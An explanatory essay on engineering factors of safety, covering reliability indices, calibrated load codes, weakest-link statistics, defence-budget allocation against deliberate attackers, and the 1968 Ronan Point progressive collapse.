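# Factors of safety and design margins against random loads and against deliberate attack

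## How a factor of safety works when loads vary by chance

A factor of safety is the strength of a part divided by the load that its designer expects it to carry. A beam that breaks under 20 tonnes and is expected to carry 10 has a factor of safety of 2. Engineers provide the extra strength because they know neither number exactly. A winter may bring more snow than usual, or a batch of concrete may come out weak. Builders have presumably always made things stronger than necessary, but putting a figure on the surplus is fairly recent. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term to a mechanics manual that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

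Snow, wind and crowds vary in ways that records can describe, and nobody aims them. An attacker, however, chooses how large a bomb is and where to put it, or how to try to break an encryption key or talk an AI model out of its safeguards. People who defend against such attacks also speak of margins. Extra strength works against random loads mostly for statistical reasons, and how much a margin protects against an attack depends on whether those reasons still apply.

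### Load and strength as two bell curves

A load is any force a structure must bear. Structural engineers separate the dead load (the weight of the building itself) from the live load (people, furniture, stored goods) and from snow, wind and earthquakes. Strength, which they usually call resistance, is the largest load a part can take before it fails. The margin is the difference between what a system can withstand and what its designer expects it to meet. For a beam, the margin is strength minus load, while the factor of safety is the ratio of strength to load. Hansson's example of a pure margin is the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

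The chance of failure also depends on how far load and strength scatter around their averages, so neither figure gives it. The derivation below follows *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (National Bureau of Standards Special Publication 577, 1980), by Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell. That report laid the basis of the present American load rules.

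Suppose that strength has mean R and standard deviation r, that load has mean Q and standard deviation q, that both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and that they vary independently of each other. The part fails when strength minus load falls below zero. The difference of two independent normal quantities is itself normal. Its mean is R − Q and, because variances add even when the quantities subtract, its standard deviation is √(r² + q²). The reliability index, β, is the distance between mean strength and mean load, counted in standard deviations of their difference:

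β = (R − Q) / √(r² + q²)

The probability of failure is then Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

In the table, the load has a mean of 100, in any unit, and a standard deviation of 20. The strength of each part has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, so a part with a mean strength of 150 has a standard deviation of 15. Strength minus load then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²) = 25, so the index is 50/25 = 2. The same steps for two stronger parts give the rest of the table.

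| Mean strength | Factor of safety | Mean margin | Standard deviation of the difference | Reliability index | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5 | 50 | 25.0 | 2.0 | 2.3% (1 in 44) |
| 200 | 2.0 | 100 | 28.3 | 3.5 | 0.02% (1 in 4,900) |
| 250 | 2.5 | 150 | 32.0 | 4.7 | 0.00014% (1 in 700,000) |

Raising the strength by a third, from 150 to 200, cuts failures to about a hundredth. Failures drop this sharply because of the shape of the tail, the rare extreme values at the end of a probability distribution. The height of the bell curve at x standard deviations from its centre is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Because the distance is squared, each further standard deviation removes a larger share of the remaining probability. Raising the index from 2 to 3 divides the failure probability by 17, from 3 to 4 by 43, and from 4 to 5 by about 110.

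Extra strength also adds comparatively little weight. Weight matters more in aircraft than almost anywhere else, yet cutting the factor of safety from 1.5 to 1.25 would save only about a tenth of the structural weight, according to *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014), a presentation on the history of NASA's and the aircraft industry's rules.

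The probabilities in the table depend on how much the load varies as well as on the factor. If the factor stays at 2 but the standard deviation of the load rises from 20 to 40, the index drops from 3.5 to 2.2 and the failure probability rises about sixtyfold, to 1.3%. Real loads can differ this much or more in how widely they vary. In the National Bureau of Standards statistics, the standard deviation is about 10% of the mean for a building's own weight, 25% for the greatest live load in fifty years, 37% for the greatest wind load, and over 100% for earthquakes. Using a single factor for all of these loads therefore leaves some structures far safer than others.

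### How judged factors became calibrated ones

For a long time engineers chose factors of safety by judgement. The US Air Corps, for example, wrote the aircraft factor of 1.5 into its requirements in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail. According to Modlin and Zipay, nobody could justify it statistically at the time, but engineers had noticed that aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely.

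Building codes worked in much the same way. They capped the calculated stress at a set fraction of the stress at which the material yields or breaks. Ellingwood's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history written for NIST, gives the example of a cap at 60% of yield, which implies a factor of safety of 5/3. No one knew what risk of failure this left. He thinks the method works well enough while building technology changes slowly and the profession can learn from its mistakes.

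Designing to permitted stresses left some structures safer than others. The National Bureau of Standards report compares two concrete roofs designed for the same snow with the same permitted stresses. The heavier roof is safer because a larger share of its load is its own weight, which the engineer can calculate closely.

In the report's second example, a structure with a calculated factor of safety of 2 cracks at its base when the wind load rises by only a fifth. The structure's weight presses on the base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls one side of the base upward with 500. The net pull is 100, and the material can take 200, which gives the factor of 2. But if the wind's pull rises to 600, the net pull reaches 200 and the base cracks. The report connects the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England with this effect.

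Disasters such as the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 and the collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof after a winter storm in 1978 gave the reformers an opportunity. In the summer of 1979 Ellingwood brought his three co-authors to the bureau. They started with beams, columns, walls and welds that just satisfied the existing rules, rather than with the question of how safe a building ought to be. They collected statistics on loads and materials and calculated the reliability index that each design already had.

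The indices varied widely. Typical steel and concrete beams under gravity loads had indices between about 2.5 and 3.1. A concrete beam with minimum reinforcement against shear had an index of only 2.0, while a brick wall had an index of 7.4 if built under inspection and 4.7 if not. Taken literally, an index of 7.4 means about one failure in 15 trillion walls, which is not credible. The National Bureau of Standards authors call such probabilities "notional" and use them only to compare designs. As *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* describes, the probabilities are also hard to check against experience, because most structures never collapse and so their real reserves of strength stay unknown.

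From this spread the four picked targets close to the middle of accepted practice: an index of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 where wind joins in, and 1.75 for earthquakes. They then searched for one simple set of load factors that would come as near as possible to the targets across the common materials and combinations of load. For dead load D and live load L, the rule that came out requires

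(resistance factor) × (nominal strength) ≥ 1.2 D + 1.6 L

where the resistance factor is a number below 1, about 0.80 to 0.85 for beams in bending. At 0.85 the rule amounts to an overall factor of safety of about 1.5 when the dead load is three times the live load, and about 1.8 when the proportions are reversed. The reserve is now largest where the load is least predictable. For wind pulling against weight, as in the Ferrybridge example, the rule multiplies the wind by 1.3 and counts only 0.9 of the dead load.

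The calibration still relied on judgement. The calculations favoured a dead-load factor of about 1.10, but the authors set it at 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept anything so low. They also left the indices for wind and earthquake lower than the others. They suspected that real buildings share these loads among more members than the calculation assumes, noted that existing buildings seemed to withstand them, and left the question for engineers to debate. The calibration made safety more even and its level explicit, but it based that level on existing practice.

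The new factors entered the American load standard in 1982. That standard is now ASCE 7, published by the American Society of Civil Engineers and adopted by reference in the International Building Code (ASCE, *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*). For parts of ordinary buildings that bend or stretch before they break, the 2022 edition (ASCE 7-22) sets a target index of 3.0. Structure magazine (2022) gives the equivalent failure rate as about 3 in 100,000 a year. The two figures agree if the index covers fifty years, the period used in the 1980 report. Over fifty years, that rate gives a failure probability of 0.15%, and Φ(−3) is 0.13%. At the same rate, if the United States has perhaps 10,000 communities, roughly one of them would see a failure from snow every three years.

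### What the reserve covers

In a building code, the reserve has to cover uncertain strength as well as unusual loads. The resistance factor allows for variation in the material and dimensions, and for error in the formula that predicts strength. For an ordinary steel beam in bending, the National Bureau of Standards report puts these at 10%, 5% and 6%, which combine, as the root of the sum of their squares, to about 13%. The report also uses larger values where the estimates were less trusted, though often the size of the increase rested only on professional judgement.

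A factor of safety of 1.5 guards against different things on an aircraft than on a building. According to Modlin and Zipay, the aircraft factor covers loads above the design limit, the resulting deflections, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. It does not cover variation in the material, which has its own statistical rules, and they reject it as a substitute for sound analysis or good workmanship.

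Engineers disagree about how well safety factors deal with human error. In the standard accounts of structural mechanics that Hansson summarises, a safety factor compensates for human error and still-unknown failure mechanisms, among other things. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing as the European structural codes were being introduced, thought gross error in design or construction was the greatest risk to the public. They complained that too much attention to partial safety factors (separate factors for each load and material) disguises this risk.

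I̶t depends on the size of the mistake.

A beam that comes out 5% too thin uses up some of the reserve but still stands. But suppose that one part in a thousand has only half its intended strength because somebody misread a drawing. In the worked example, a part meant to have a strength of 250 would then have 125 and fail with a probability of about 14%. Such blunders would cause about 14 failures in every 100,000 parts, compared with about 0.14 from chance variation. Raising the intended strength to 300 would cut the blunder failures to about 2.3 in 100,000, still far more than chance variation causes. It would do little against a worse mistake, because a part with a quarter of its intended strength would still fail about nine times in ten. Inspection and checking are needed to catch blunders, and Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, observes that practice still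 relies on quality assurance and robust design alongside the reliability calculation.

One argument for keeping some crude surplus beyond what calculations require is that, as Hansson puts it, it is hard to see how a calculation could correct itself for the possibility that it is wrong. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors*, therefore treat the two methods as complements and consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that nobody can give a meaningful probability.

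### Three assumptions behind the arithmetic

The failure probabilities above hold only if the designer can learn from records how the load is distributed, the load does not depend on where the structure is weak, and the designer considered that kind of load.

Load records describe ordinary years well, but they are too short to describe the tail of the distribution, where failures occur. Snow measurements in the United States go back well under 150 years, and under 50 at many sites, Structure magazine reports, but the target is one failure in about 30,000 years. Engineers therefore have to extend a fitted curve far past anything measured, and the result depends on which curve they choose. Suppose that load and strength in the worked example follow lognormal distributions (their logarithms are normal) with the same means and standard deviations as before. The failure probabilities become about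 2.9%, 0.07% and 0.0013%. The figure for the weakest part is close to the earlier one, but the figure for the strongest is nearly ten times higher. The calculated value of a margin depends more on the unobserved tail as the margin grows.

More data can correct some of this. The 1980 snow factor of 1.6 was based on average snow behaviour at eight locations. For ASCE 7-22, researchers analysed nearly 8,000 measurement sites with forty more years of records. They found that places like Baltimore, where snow usually melts between storms but occasionally piles up, needed a larger reserve than places with reliably snowy winters. Baltimore's factored ground load rose from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot, which added about 1% to the cost of a snow-sensitive metal building. The correction works because snowfall does not change in response to stronger roofs.

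The derivation assumes that load and strength vary independently, so heavy loads are no more likely to fall on weak parts than on strong ones. Suppose instead that the heaviest loads always fell on the weakest parts. In the extreme case the two standard deviations add directly, so for a part with a mean strength of 200, the difference between strength and load has a standard deviation of 40 instead of 28. The index falls from 3.5 to 2.5 and the failure probability rises thirtyfold, to 0.6%, although the factor of safety is still 2. Natural loads occasionally come close to this. Rainwater on a flat roof runs to wherever the roof sags and makes it sag further, an effect called ponding, which the National Bureau of Standards report lists among the forms of collapse. Usually, though, a gust is no more likely to strike a bad weld than a good one. An attacker with a set of drawings can look for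 the weakest of many parts, which raises the failure probability by more than this model of one load and one strength can show.

The 1980 factors apply to dead and live loads, snow, wind and earthquakes. They expressly exclude vehicles on bridges and pressure surges inside nuclear reactor containments. Engineers call the set of loads and events that a system must withstand its design basis. It grows with experience. ASCE now also lists floods, tsunamis and fire, and it gave tornadoes their own chapter only in the 2022 edition. Strength against one kind of load may be nearly useless against another. The material in the Ferrybridge-type example could take 1,800 pounds per square inch in compression but only 200 in tension. Similarly, a column with an index of 3 for the weight above it has no calculated index for a blow from the side unless someone considered that load.

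## What changes when an attacker chooses the point of failure

The reliability index compares one load with one strength, but a building or a fence has many parts, some weaker than others. How much the weak parts matter depends on how the load reaches them. Every link in a chain carries the full load, so the chain breaks at its weakest link whether or not anyone targets it. A runaway lorry hits a building in only one place, usually one of ordinary strength. An attacker may also hit only one place but can choose which, and this makes the building about as vulnerable as a chain. The building's weakest link is the easiest part to break among those whose failure would bring down the whole building.

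### The weakest of many parts

Leonardo da Vinci tested iron wires of different lengths and concluded that the shorter ones hold more (*Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics*, 2026). In *A Historical Note on the Application of the "Weakest-Link" Idea*, Lieblein (1953) found no calculation of this effect earlier than those W. S. Chaplin, a professor of civil engineering in Tokyo, published in 1880 and 1882. Chaplin treated a long bar as a row of short pieces, all of which have to hold. His method gave the Niagara suspension bridge a factor of safety of 2.76 instead of 3.07.

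The mathematics is short. Suppose that a single link fails at a load of x or less with probability P(x), and that the links vary independently of each other. A chain of n links survives the load only if every link does, so it fails with probability

Pₙ(x) = 1 − (1 − P(x))ⁿ

If the strengths of 100 parts follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20, a blow of 150 is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. A blow to a random part then has a 0.62% chance of breaking it (Φ(−2.5)), or about 1 in 160. The chance that at least one of the 100 parts is weaker than 150 is 1 − (1 − 0.0062)¹⁰⁰, or 46%, so an attacker who knows which part is weakest succeeds about 75 times as often with the same blow. The average part's factor of safety is 1.33 whether the blow is random or targeted.

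The result for larger numbers of parts depends on the tail of the strength distribution. Waloddi Weibull, a Swedish engineer, set out his theory in *A statistical theory of the strength of materials* (1939). In its simplest form his formula for a single link is

P(x) = 1 − e^(−(x/x₀)^m)

where x₀ sets the general level of strength and a higher m means less scatter. If n links all have to hold, the exponent is n times as large. That has the same effect as replacing x₀ with x₀/n^(1/m), so the average strength of the chain shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/m). Gustafsson (2014), in *Lecture Notes on Some Probabilistic Strength Calculation Models*, gives the scatter that goes with each m. At m = 10 the standard deviation is about 12% of the mean.

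The statistician Emil Gumbel studied the largest and smallest values of samples and lectured on them at the National Bureau of Standards (*Statistical Theory of Extreme Values and Some Practical Applications*, 1954). As a sample grows, the distribution of its minimum approaches one of a few standard forms, depending on the tail of the distribution sampled. For bell-curve strengths the limit is the Gumbel distribution, and the minimum falls slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n. For Weibull strengths the minimum falls faster. In the table both kinds of part have a mean strength of 200.

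| Number of parts | Mean strength of the weakest, bell curve | Chance that a blow of 150 breaks it, bell curve | Mean strength of the weakest, Weibull with m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.6% | 200 |
| 10 | 169 | 6% | 159 |
| 100 | 150 | 46% | 126 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 99.8% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 123 | nearly 100% | 80 |

If part strengths follow a Weibull distribution, an attacker who can choose among 10,000 points needs only 40% of the blow that would break an average part. If strengths follow a bell curve, the figure is 62%. The Weibull strengths have slightly more scatter, but this explains less than half of the gap, because the figure for a bell curve with the same scatter would be 53%.

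Some materials do better than either column. Weibull (1951), in *A Statistical Distribution Function of Wide Applicability*, fitted 389 routine tests of a Bofors steel with a version of his formula that includes a minimum strength. It fitted well, while a bell curve fitted badly. The minimum was about 85% of the average strength, so if the formula is right, an attacker could search any number of pieces of this steel and find none more than about 15% weaker than average. But 389 tests are little evidence about the weakest piece in 10,000, and Weibull doubted that it made sense to speak of a "correct" distribution.

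Physicists have also questioned the assumption that links are independent. Small cracks inside a solid change the stress around each other, and Alava, Nukala and Zapperi (2009), in *Size effects in statistical fracture*, consider independence difficult to justify in practice. Bertalan, Shekhawat and colleagues (2014), in *Fracture strength*, go further and doubt that Weibull's statistics apply to most practical cases. Their objection concerns damage that builds up inside a material before it breaks, so it applies less to separate doors or columns. These may still share a source of weakness, such as a bad batch of steel, which reduces what an attacker gains by choosing which part to strike. If half the variance in strength in the 100-part example is common to all the parts, the weakest part's strength averages about 165 instead of 150, and the blow of 150 succeeds in about 17% of cases instead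 of 46%.

### When the attacker can inspect only some parts

Most attackers can do better than hitting a part at random, but don't know for certain which part is weakest. Suppose that an attacker can examine only 10 of the 100 parts and has no hint about which to examine. The weakest of those 10 has an average strength of 169, and a blow of 150 breaks it in 6% of cases. If the attacker examines 50 parts, the weakest has an average strength of 155, and the same blow breaks it in 27% of cases.

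The first few inspections reduce the force needed the most. After ten, the expected strength of the target has fallen more than halfway from 200 to 150. But an attacker who can deliver no more than 150 has to keep looking, because each further part inspected raises the chance of success by only about half a percentage point.

An attacker might instead be able to inspect every part, but only from the outside. If the error in judging a part's strength has a standard deviation of 20, as large as the real scatter, the part that looks weakest has a true strength of about 165 on average. A blow to that part succeeds in about 17% of cases, so even a rough survey makes success more than 25 times as likely as it is with a random hit.

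An attacker who knows nothing about the 100 parts can strike each in turn instead of inspecting them, and also has a 46% chance of breaking at least one. This is hardly practical with bombs, since every attempt is expensive and alerts the defender. But Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, note that some computer attacks cost the attacker next to nothing. Secrecy about weak points gives much less protection against such attacks.

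### Extra strength in every part

Strengthening every part still helps because it raises the strength of the weakest one. In the 100-part example, raising the mean from 200 to 227 while keeping the standard deviation at 20 brings the informed attacker's chance back down to 0.6%. With 10,000 parts, the mean would have to be 247. A moderate increase in the factor of safety can therefore compensate for the attacker's choice of target when strengths follow a bell curve. Weibull strengths with m = 10 require a larger increase, to about 1.6 times the original strength for 100 parts and 2.5 times for 10,000.

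Making the parts more uniform can be as effective. If the mean stays at 200 but the standard deviation falls to 10, the weakest of 100 parts averages 175, and a blow of 150 breaks that weakest part in about 3 cases in 100,000. Chaplin had already urged engineers to publish the variation in their test results as well as the average, because nobody could choose a factor of safety properly without knowing the variation.

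All these figures assume that the blow stays at 150. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and adjusts the attack to it, may respond to thicker walls with a larger bomb. A blow of 177 succeeds 46% of the time against parts with a mean strength of 227, as 150 did before. A margin of this kind therefore protects against attackers who cannot obtain the extra force.

### Dividing a defence budget

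A defender with limited money has to decide which parts to strengthen. Azaiez and Bier treat this as a contest over attack cost, which is the least money, time, skill and risk an attacker needs to succeed. They distinguish series systems, which fail if any part fails, from parallel systems, which fail only if all parts do. A pipeline is a series system because a break anywhere stops the flow, while two pumps that can each do the whole job form a parallel system.

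In Azaiez and Bier's model, the defender spends first, and the attacker sees the result before choosing which part to attack. Each unit of money adds the same amount to the cost of attacking whichever part receives it. In a series system, the attacker starts with the part that has the lowest ratio of attack cost to chance of success. Azaiez and Bier prove that the defender should spend on that part until its ratio equals the next lowest, then raise both ratios together until they match the third lowest, and so on until the money runs out.

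Suppose that a series system has three parts, which cost 2, 5 and 9 to attack, that attacks always succeed, and that the defender has 6 to spend.

| Use of the budget | Cost of attacking each part afterwards | Attack cost of the system |
|---|---|---|
| All on the strongest part | 2, 5, 15 | 2 |
| Equal shares | 4, 7, 11 | 4 |
| All on the weakest part | 8, 5, 9 | 5 |
| Levelling up | 6.5, 6.5, 9 | 6.5 |

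In levelling up, the defender spends 3 to raise the weakest part from 2 to 5, then spends the other 3 to raise two parts by 1.5 each. The return falls as more parts draw level, because the defender has to pay to strengthen each of them while the attacker pays to defeat only one. The first unit of money adds a full unit to the attack cost, but once all three parts are level, each unit adds only a third. In a series of 100 equal parts, each unit would add a hundredth.

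The rule is simple partly because money is equally effective on every part. Azaiez and Bier find that when some parts are much cheaper to improve, a defender may do better to start with those. But if the attacker can afford only one route, defending anything except its most attractive targets may be pointless.

The best way to divide a defence budget among several sites depends on whether the threat is random or deliberate. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the problem for both kinds of risk, assuming that damage falls linearly as spending rises. They would concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is random, and spread it to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary.

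A small example shows how far the two policies can differ. An incident at site A would do 100 units of damage, and each unit of money spent there reduces this by 5. An incident at site B would do 90, and each unit of money spent there reduces this by 10. The budget is 8 units of money.

| Use of the budget | Damage at A | Damage at B | Average, if each site is equally likely to be hit | Damage, if an attacker chooses the site |
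|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| In proportion to the damage at stake | 79 | 52 | 66 | 79 |
| 6 on A and 2 on B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Spending everything on B gives the best result against accidents but the worst against an attacker, who attacks A instead. Golany and colleagues note that proportional spending is common practice, but it matches neither of their solutions. In the example, it is second best against both accidents and an attacker.

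In *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Defense of Simple Series and Parallel Systems*, Bier and Abhichandani (2003) treat defence against an adaptable adversary as a problem for game theory rather than decision theory. Decision theory would start from the probability that each site will be hit, but that probability changes with the defender's spending, and analysts disagree about whether it can be estimated at all.

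One objection to levelling up is that real attackers rarely know a system as well as the model assumes. Azaiez and Bier reply that an attacker with less knowledge will pay more on average, so their result is a lower bound on the attacker's expected cost. In the three-part example, levelling up helps against an informed attacker and makes no difference against one who picks a part at random. The random attacker pays 7.3 on average under all four uses of the budget, because the costs of the three parts always add up to 22.

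The defender's ignorance is a bigger problem. A defender who mistakes the strongest part for the weakest spends the whole budget on it and leaves the attack cost at 2. Azaiez and Bier also admit that their method can waste money, since it keeps raising the attack cost even when no likely attacker could afford to attack. The defender needs some idea of the attacker's limits to know when to stop.

### When the attacker has to break everything

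Redundancy shifts the advantage to the defender. If the parts that cost 2, 5 and 9 to attack are in parallel, the attacker has to disable all three, at a total cost of 16. A defence budget of 6 raises this total to 22 however the defender divides it among the parts. If the parts are in series, the best use of the same budget raises the attacker's cost to only 6.5.

Where the money goes matters if attacks can fail. Azaiez and Bier assume that the attacker tries each part only once and continues until the system is down or clearly cannot be brought down. Suppose a system goes down only if both of its pumps fail, and each pump costs 4 to attack. The sturdy pump survives an attack 80% of the time and the fragile one 20%. An attacker who starts with the sturdy pump pays 4, then pays for the second attack only if the first succeeds, so the expected cost is 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8. Starting with the fragile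 pump would have an expected cost of 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2. Starting with the sturdy pump costs less because the first attack is more likely to fail, and the attacker can then stop.

The defender should therefore strengthen the sturdy pump first. Spending 2 on it raises the expected attack cost from 4.8 to 6.8, while spending the same amount on the fragile pump raises it only to 5.2. This contradicts the usual advice to fix the weakest part, and it depends on the attacker counting costs in this way. If the attacker can easily afford both attacks, making one more expensive achieves little.

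*Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) models a defender and an attacker who each choose how much effort to put into each part of a system. In the simplest version of the model, a part survives with probability t/(t + T), where t is the effort put into defending it and T the effort put into attacking it. Suppose the defender puts 1 unit of effort into each of three parts, and the attacker splits 1 unit equally among them. Each part then has a 75% chance of surviving. If the parts are in series, the attacker brings the system down 58% of the time, despite using a third of the defender's total effort. If they are in parallel, the attacker succeeds 1.6% of the time. Hausken finds that a series system can still be safe if attacking is inefficient enough and a small advantage in effort is nearly decisive.

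Scatter in strength weakens a chain, but it can be useful where an attacker or a crack has to get past every part. Gustafsson compares this with a zipper, whose strongest link determines how hard it is to open. In his calculation for a crack running through wood, the strength that 95% of specimens exceed more than doubles when the path has ten stretches instead of one.

These results for parallel systems assume that the attacker must attack each part separately. Two pumps in the same room are a single target for a bomb, and three locks that open with the same key are little better than one. A defender who counts spare parts can overestimate the protection, which depends on how many different things the attacker must do.

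In a structure, the surviving parts must also be able to carry the lost part's load. Alava and colleagues describe two models of a bundle of fibres under load. If a broken fibre's load spreads equally over all the others, the strength per fibre settles at a nonzero value and becomes more predictable as the bundle grows. If the load goes only to the broken fibre's neighbours, they become more likely to break in turn, and the average strength per fibre falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of fibres.

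## Ronan Point: a small explosion and a missing load path

Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of council flats in Canning Town, east London, had no frame of beams and columns. Its builder, Taylor Woodrow-Anglian, stacked factory-made concrete panels using a Danish method called the Larsen-Nielsen system. Each floor rested on the walls beneath it, and each wall was the only support for the wall above. The corners had no alternate load path, which is another route by which a building can carry its weight when it loses a support. The builders finished on 11 March 1968, and one corner fell nine weeks later.

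### How the corner fell

At about 5.45 am on 16 May, Ivy Hodge went to make tea in her 18th-floor flat. Gas had leaked overnight through a faulty nut on the hose to her cooker, and a public inquiry under the barrister Hugh Griffiths concluded that her match ignited it.

*What went wrong and why* (1968), in the trade magazine Building, gives the inquiry's account of what followed. The explosion blew out the kitchen's outer walls, which carried no load, and the flank wall (the load-bearing end wall) beside the living room and bedroom. The floor slabs above lost their support and fell. The next storey's wall and floor followed, and so on up to the roof. The debris landed on the floors below, which could not withstand the weight and impact, and the corner collapsed storey by storey down to the concrete podium. Engineers call this a progressive collapse, in which a local failure spreads from part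 to part until the damage is out of proportion to its cause.

The collapse killed four people and injured seventeen. *The LPS files*, a 2025 investigation of archive documents by Apps and Brack, counts a fifth victim, who died later in hospital. The toll could easily have been higher, but on most floors the collapse destroyed the living rooms while people were asleep in their bedrooms, and three of the four flats directly above Hodge's were empty.

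Hodge never remembered lighting a match. Sam Webb, an architect who later campaigned for the tenants, suspected that an electrical fault had caused a first, smaller explosion, and eighteen residents reported hearing two explosions. Settling what happened would change who or what was to blame for the gas explosion, but it wouldn't change the explanation of why the corner of the building fell.

### How strong the explosion was

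The contractor claimed that the explosion had reached 600 pounds per square inch, or about 4,100 kilonewtons per square metre (kN/m²). One kN/m² is roughly the weight of 100 kg on every square metre. A gas leak could not have produced that pressure. Government scientists put the limit for perfectly mixed gas and air in a sealed room at about 700 kN/m² in the Building Research Establishment's *The structure of Ronan Point and other Taylor Woodrow-Anglian buildings* (1985).

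The inquiry's evidence suggested a far lower pressure. Hodge's hearing was undamaged, which suggested that the pressure was below 70 kN/m², according to an engineering case study from UNC Charlotte. The investigators estimated that a pressure of only 1.7 kN/m² moved the kitchen and living-room walls, and that 21 kN/m² (3 pounds per square inch) moved the outer wall. The table compares these pressures with others. The wind pressures are calculated from wind speed alone, as half the density of air times the speed squared.

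| Event | Pressure (kN/m²) |
|---|---|
| Wind of 63 mph, the speed used in the design | 0.5 |
| Wind of 105 mph, expected near the top about once in 60 years | 1.3 |
| Kitchen and living-room walls move | 1.7 |
| Level that domestic gas explosions rarely exceed | 20 |
| Outer wall moves | 21 |
| Perfectly mixed gas in a sealed room | 700 |

So the explosion was probably near the top of the ordinary range for a domestic gas leak. Most such explosions stay well below the theoretical maximum pressure because windows and light walls break first and let the gas escape.

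### Strength in the wrong direction

Ronan Point had a margin against the loads its designers had considered. The Building Research Establishment calculated a peak stress of about 13 newtons per square millimetre in the most heavily loaded joints, near the bottom of the tower, under the weight of the building and its contents and a wind expected once in fifty years. Well-made joints of this type had failed in tests at about 25 newtons per square millimetre, so the factor of safety was nearly 2.

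None of this reserve helped the wall resist a push from inside. At 21 kN/m², the outward push on a strip of wall one metre wide and one storey high is about five tonnes. At the foot of the tower, the same width of wall carried about 70 tonnes of weight. Concrete panels carry weight well, but mainly friction and some light tying at the joints kept these from sliding outwards. A larger factor of safety against wind would not have been enough either, because the outer wall moved at about sixteen times the pressure of a 105 mph wind.

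The explosion also weakened the joint it was pushing against. The gas pushed the ceiling slab up as well as the wall out, and a pressure of 17 kN/m² can lift a loose concrete slab 70 centimetres thick, far thicker than the floor of a flat. As the slab rose, it took weight off the top of the wall, which reduced the friction holding the wall in place. The usual calculation of failure probability treats load and strength as independent, but here the load reduced the strength.

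The designers had followed the rules, but Griffiths and his colleagues concluded that the extent of the collapse was "inherent in the design" and found a "blind spot" among many of those who worked with this type of construction. According to Engineer-it's *Structural design failures*, the concrete code that engineers used, CP114, dealt mainly with beams and columns cast on site and gave little guidance on how to connect panels. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1968) records that a European concrete committee issued a report in July 1967 warning of progressive collapse in large-panel buildings, and that copies went to the British Standards Institution a few weeks later, when Ronan Point had already been under construction for a year.

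The inquiry also thought that the margin against ordinary loads was smaller than it looked. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so the 105 mph wind would have exerted almost three times the pressure of the 63 mph wind assumed in the design. Such a wind could have pulled the walls outward by suction and opened the joints as the tower bent, and a fire could have arched the floors and rotated the joints. The Building Research Establishment was less worried about wind. By late 1984 the repaired tower had withstood a storm whose bending force was 74% of that assumed in design, without visible distress. However, the repairs had included steel angles at the joints, so this is limited evidence about the original building.

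### What chance found, an attacker could have found

The collapse at Ronan Point was an accident, not an attack. Each corner of the block depended on a stack of flank walls, and the loss of any one of them could cause a collapse. Suppose that, in any year, one flat in 100,000 has an explosion strong enough to push out a load-bearing wall. A block of 110 flats, like Ronan Point, would then have about one chance in 900 of a collapse each year, which its owner might consider tolerable. But the inquiry counted some 30,000 flats in taller system-built blocks. If all of them shared the weakness, one block would collapse about every three years.

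An attacker would not have needed so many opportunities. The drawings showed that nothing else could carry the load if a flank wall was lost, and gas from a cooker hose had supplied enough energy to remove one. An attacker would have needed very few resources to cause damage on this scale. Thicker panels might have made an attack somewhat harder, but the corner would still have depended on each wall.

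### What was inside the joints

The housing minister, Anthony Greenwood, told Parliament in November 1968 that the inquiry did not blame faulty workmanship, according to Hansard. He asked an MP to withdraw the word "sub-standard". But in 1986, at Webb's insistence, the council dismantled the rebuilt tower floor by floor so that people could examine the joints.

Webb had expected bad workmanship but was shocked by how much there was. He said not a single joint was correct. The builders had left fixing straps unattached and had not wound down the levelling nuts, so panels rested on bolts instead of a bed of mortar. Some of the critical joints between floor and flank wall held less than half the specified mortar. Investigators also found newspaper and tin cans in the joints.

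In notes published in *Ronan Point*, on the campaign site Tower Blocks UK, Webb calculated that six bolts near the foot of the wall each carried about 125 tonnes. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the mortar carried no load. Before the dismantling, the Building Research Establishment had considered a less severe case, in which sound mortar filled only half the width of a joint. The stress in the mortar would then double, using up almost all of the factor of safety of 2. The scientists called the remaining margin unacceptable, but only at the ends of the walls in the lower eight storeys.

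The tower nevertheless carried its own weight for eighteen years, with help from the steel angles in its later years. The factor of safety against weight seems to have made up for a great deal of poor workmanship, as engineers hope it will. Poor joints may also have made the flank wall easier to push out, but good joints would not have given the floors above a second support, so the inquiry was probably right to treat the design as the main cause.

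Officials could have known about such defects earlier. Apps and Brack found a two-page report written in February 1964 by a technician at the Building Research Station, the Establishment's forerunner. The technician had seen misplaced steel loops and missing bars in the joints of similar towers that another firm was building in Rugby, and feared that bolts were carrying the load. The station never sent the report to the government.

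### The British rules on disproportionate collapse

In August 1968 the government told councils to cut off the gas to blocks that seemed at risk. After the inquiry reported, the government told them to examine all large-panel blocks over six storeys, and in 1970 it amended the Building Regulations for new buildings of five or more storeys. The principle behind the amendment is that a collapse must not be out of proportion to the accident that caused it.

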